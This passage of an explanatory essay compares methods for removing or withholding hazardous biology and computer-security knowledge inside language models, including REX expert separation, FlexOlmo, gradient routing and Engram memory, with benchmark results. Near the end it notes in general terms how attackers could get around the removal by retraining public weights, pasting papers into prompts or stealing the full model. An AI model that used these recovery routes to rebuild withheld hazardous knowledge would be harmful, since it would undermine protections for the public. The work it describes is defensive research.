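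The retrieval side would be easier to build than the model. Microsoft's company search already has to enforce each employee's permissions, and a store of restricted biology would need the same kind of check with stricter vetting. On the model side, O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered version passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions, and they acknowledge that their models are weaker than other public models of the same size. A virologist with access to Rosalind would have no reason to switch to one of them, even if it came with an excellent store.

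## Removable knowledge inside the model

A developer could train a model on virology but confine that knowledge to a removable part of the network, instead of filtering the subject out of the training data. The public would get the model without that part, and the virologist would get the whole model. If such designs work, the third premise in the worry about losing retrieval, that nothing inside a model can do what a retrieval store does, is at least partly wrong.

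### Moving hazardous knowledge into new experts

Many current models are mixtures of experts. In an ordinary model, every token passes through the same large MLP block in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller blocks there, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. The layer runs only the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

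Here x is the token's internal state, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it, and the sum runs over the selected experts. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers, and the router selects eight per layer for each token. The name "expert" is misleading because hazardous and general knowledge are mixed across all of them.

REX, the method in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, separates the two kinds of knowledge in a model that has already finished its main training. The researchers, at Shanghai AI Laboratory, first count how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for general text:

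Δᵢ = frequency on hazardous text − frequency on general text

In each layer, the method copies the eight experts with the largest difference and adds the copies as new experts with their own router weights. It also scales the originals down to 30–70% of their strength, which weakens the hazardous knowledge in them.

Next, they train the model on both kinds of text. On general text, the router may not choose the new experts, so the original ones have to manage alone, and their hazardous knowledge fades without practice. Hazardous text can't change the original experts at all. It trains the router and, in some settings, the new experts. Let z be the average share of the routing weight that goes to the new experts. Training adds a penalty when z is on the wrong side of a limit:

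penalty on hazardous text = a · max(0, 0.75 − z)

penalty on general text = b · max(0, z − 0.02)

These are the limits for Qwen3.5, and a and b set the strength of each penalty. Another penalty keeps the new experts out of the top eight on general text. For biology, the new experts' share of the weight on hazardous text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. In four of the six settings, the copies stayed fixed during this stage, so "moving" the knowledge meant copying it and letting the originals lose it.

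The researchers then keep a copy and delete the new experts and their router weights. They clean up what remains with a light round of RMU unlearning to produce the public version.

They tested three models on two of WMDP's subjects, where random guessing scores 25%. They also trained each model further on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, in two ways. The first was to put the removed experts back, train the whole model and cut them out again, which a developer can do. The second was to train the public version directly, which is the only option for someone who has just that version.

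| Model and subject | Original | Public version | Trained with the experts, then cut | Public version trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3.5, computer security | 57.6% | 28.2% | 27.3% | 35.9% |
| Intern-S2, computer security | 58.9% | 26.3% | 29.8% | 35.9% |
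| Gemma 4, computer security | 50.8% | 29.4% | 34.0% | 35.7% |

The public versions start out near chance, but deleting the experts accounts for only part of the drop. On biology, the deletion alone lowered Qwen3.5's score from 83.2% to 62.9%, and the cleanup then lowered it to near chance. Applying the same cleanup to the original model, without adding any experts, brought its score to 41.6%.

When the researchers put the experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5, its score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. They conclude that the experts store the knowledge. But the cleanup altered only a few early layers, and part of the rise may have come from the returned experts giving hazardous tokens a way around the damage.

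Still, it matters which experts are deleted. Before the cleanup, Intern-S2 scored 79.4% on biology. Deleting the new experts lowered its score to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9% on average.

The last column of the table matters most for a model with public weights. After direct training, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 had almost the same biology scores as they'd had after the deletion but before the cleanup. The training seems to have undone the cleanup but not the deletion. In the other four settings, part of the cleanup's effect survived too. Models that received only the cleanup recovered more, returning to between 71.5% and 81.0% on biology, so deletion improves on RMU.

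However, the researchers had removed life-science material from the instructions. An attacker would instead train on virology, which the experiments did not include. The last column therefore probably underestimates what an attacker could recover.

### What goes missing along with the hazard

The researchers report that Qwen3.5 with the new experts removed scores less than 3 points lower on MMLU than the same model with them. The public version for biology scored 5.2 points lower than the original Qwen3.5.

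Most of the loss in accuracy was in neighbouring subjects. On MMLU's ten biology and health subjects, Qwen3.5 dropped from 86.9% to 66.9%, Intern-S2 from 88.7% to 68.2%, and Gemma 4 from 81.5% to 59.8%. The developer's further training recovered only part of this, leaving the models 12 to 15 points below the originals. A hospital using them would get less accurate answers to everyday questions unrelated to weapons. Removing knowledge of computer security had a similar effect on the four computer-science subjects, where Gemma 4 fell from 69.7% to 47.3%.

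The virologist would do much better with the full version. After the same further training, it scored 2.3 to 6.0 points lower on the hazardous subjects than the original model.

In *Safin-1.5*, Zheng, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied REX to their own model, using one set of new experts for both subjects. After further training and a second deletion, the model scored 40.8% on biology and 32.5% on computer security, down from 82.6% and 58.3% originally. A round of safety training, again with the experts attached, raised these scores only to 43.7% and 33.2%. Training the public version directly brought biology back to 64.0%, much as before. Both papers come from the same laboratory and share a lead author, Cheng Jin, so this isn't an independent check.

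Zheng and colleagues present the shared set as an advantage because one deletion covers both subjects, but a developer who wants to withhold only one subject would need separate experts for each. Giving the virologist the shared experts would also give her the computer security knowledge, which she doesn't need.

### Experts that belong to data owners

Removable experts can also divide knowledge by source. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI in which each expert comes from a different data owner. A hospital network, for example, could contribute an expert trained on its records without sharing the records.

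Each data owner starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion weights. The owner copies the model's MLP blocks to make a new expert, then trains only that copy and its row in the router on private data. The row starts as the average of vectors that represent a sample of the owner's documents, so the router tends to send similar text to that expert. Because every expert was trained alongside the same frozen public model, the developer can combine them without training on everyone's data together.

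The full model has a public expert and seven experts in subjects such as news, code and mathematics. It averaged 52.4 across a range of benchmarks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone.

To withdraw an owner's data, the operator deletes that owner's expert and its router row, with no further training. This removes the data more cleanly than REX does, because the other experts never trained on it, whereas REX has to extract knowledge already spread through the network. But, as with SILO, the guarantee covers the owner's data, not every fact in it, since the public expert may have learned the same fact elsewhere.

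Shi and colleagues tested removal by deleting the news expert. The model got worse at writing news, and its performance on other tasks barely changed. This is weak evidence that the model lost knowledge, because the public model, trained on text with the news articles filtered out, already scored 76.0 on the same writing test, against 80.7 for the full model. The test measures how well a model writes news, so it can't show whether a particular story is gone. The seven data sets were also mostly stand-ins for private data, and the news came from an ordinary web crawl.

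Sharing an expert can expose some of the text it was trained on. Shi and colleagues prompted each model with the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and sampled ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 0.1% for the public model, 0.7% for the combined model, and 1.6% for a separate model trained on the mathematics data. For sensitive data, they recommend training methods that formally limit what the weights can reveal about any one record. A hospital should follow this advice because it can't recall an expert that others have already downloaded.

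### Reserving weights before training starts

REX borrows one of its steps, controlling which weights a given text may change, from methods that sort knowledge while the model first learns it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improve on one such method, called gradient routing. They reserve some neurons and attention heads (the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens) for the knowledge they may want to remove. When the training text has a hazardous label, the program computes the gradient as usual but applies it only to the reserved weights:

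update = (gradient for the reserved weights, 0 for all others)

When the text has a harmless label, the program switches off the reserved weights, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text with an uncertain label trains all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method's main advantage over data filtering is that it tolerates wrong labels. Shilov and colleagues point out that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance*, when set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, is right about only 44% of the documents it flags. If it were set to flag fewer documents, it would miss more hazardous ones, and the whole network would learn from them. With reserved weights, a missed document mostly changes those weights, because they already handle the subject.

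They tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. Whenever the labels missed some of the Spanish, their method removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering did, but left the model worse at English. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

They also trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At the same level of general ability, it contained less biology knowledge than models trained with either of two filters. Training took about 6% more computation to reach a given level of general knowledge. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the knowledge, seven times as many as after RMU. The number was the same after the stricter filter and 85 million after the weaker one, so the method resists retraining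 about as well as filtering does.

Wrong labels may be less of a problem for filtering than this suggests. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can filter effectively if the developer sets it to remove more text and spends more on training. But filtering still leaves the developer with nothing to give back to the virologist, whereas a developer who used reserved weights could keep a copy of them for her.

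Both experiments used very small models, and the method requires training from scratch. When the REX researchers applied only the masking rule to their expanded Intern-S2, the model still scored 68.4% on biology after they deleted the new experts, compared with 64.3% for the full REX procedure before cleanup. Masking stops hazardous text from changing the original experts, but it doesn't remove knowledge they already contain.

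### Lookup tables in the network

The built-in memory that Bi and colleagues studied works as a lookup table. In DeepSeek's Engram, a memory of this kind, the last few tokens serve as the key for looking up a stored vector. The network then adds that vector to its internal state h:

h′ = h + g · m

The vector m comes from the table, and g controls how much m affects the output. Setting g to zero switches the memory off and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Bi and colleagues built a router that chooses whether to use the memory for each question. On the laboratory-protocol questions, where the memory had lowered the accuracy of a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, the router brought it back up to 61%.

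That is a useful switch, but the experiments measured accuracy and did not test deletion. A developer could in principle blank the entries for a drug's name. But the entries are vectors, so nobody can read one to see whether it contains the dose, and the main network may have learned the dose as well. A Limited Memory Language Model makes facts much easier to remove because its database stores them in readable form.

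### Who can remove what

An operator can use these controls only if it has the weights. If the hospital rents a model, only the vendor can delete an expert from it. If the hospital ran FlexOlmo on its own computers, it could delete an expert about as easily as the pharmacist deletes a file.

A developer that hosts its model may not need to delete anything. In two settings, the REX researchers compared deleting the new experts with blocking the router from choosing them, and the scores matched within the margin of error. The developer could therefore run one model and let the router use those experts only for approved users. This would withhold knowledge by topic while keeping it in the weights instead of a store. The researchers propose a full version for authorised users and a cut version for the public, but they have demonstrated only a difference in test scores, not a working access system.

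REX also clearly changes the answers, at least on multiple-choice questions. Bypasses are a bigger problem. Anyone with the public weights can retrain them, and a user can still paste a virology paper into the prompt. Hosting the model without offering fine-tuning prevents users from retraining it, but they can still paste in the paper. The developer also has to protect the full version from theft, since a thief could use the hazardous knowledge in it.

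Removal is easier to check than with ordinary unlearning, because the developer can ask the same questions with the experts on and off. But an auditor can't list the facts in an expert. The closest thing to provenance is a record of which experts processed each token. In FlexOlmo, that record might suggest that the hospital network's data influenced an answer, but it couldn't identify the guideline. Often it would be unclear even whose data was involved, because the router uses several experts at once and frequently includes the public one.

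The pharmacist's problem is too small for any of these tools. If the hospital network had trained an expert on all its guidelines, she could remove the withdrawn dose on Monday only by removing every other guideline too. Giving each guideline its own expert would avoid that, but FlexOlmo's seven added experts account for about 30 billion of its 37 billion weights:

30 billion ÷ 7 ≈ 4.3 billion weights per expert

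A thousand guidelines would then need 4.3 trillion weights. REX doesn't help her either. Separating biology in Qwen3.5 with REX took 164 million tokens of hazardous text. The vendor would also have to know in advance which dose the issuing body would withdraw.

So the third premise is wrong for whole topics and for all of a data owner's data, because a developer can remove or withhold these inside the model, though REX's removal is incomplete. The premise still holds for a single document, and for tracing a claim to a source that someone can read. The virologist could benefit from both approaches, with the full version of the model providing knowledge of her field and a restricted store supplying the papers and recording which ones she received.
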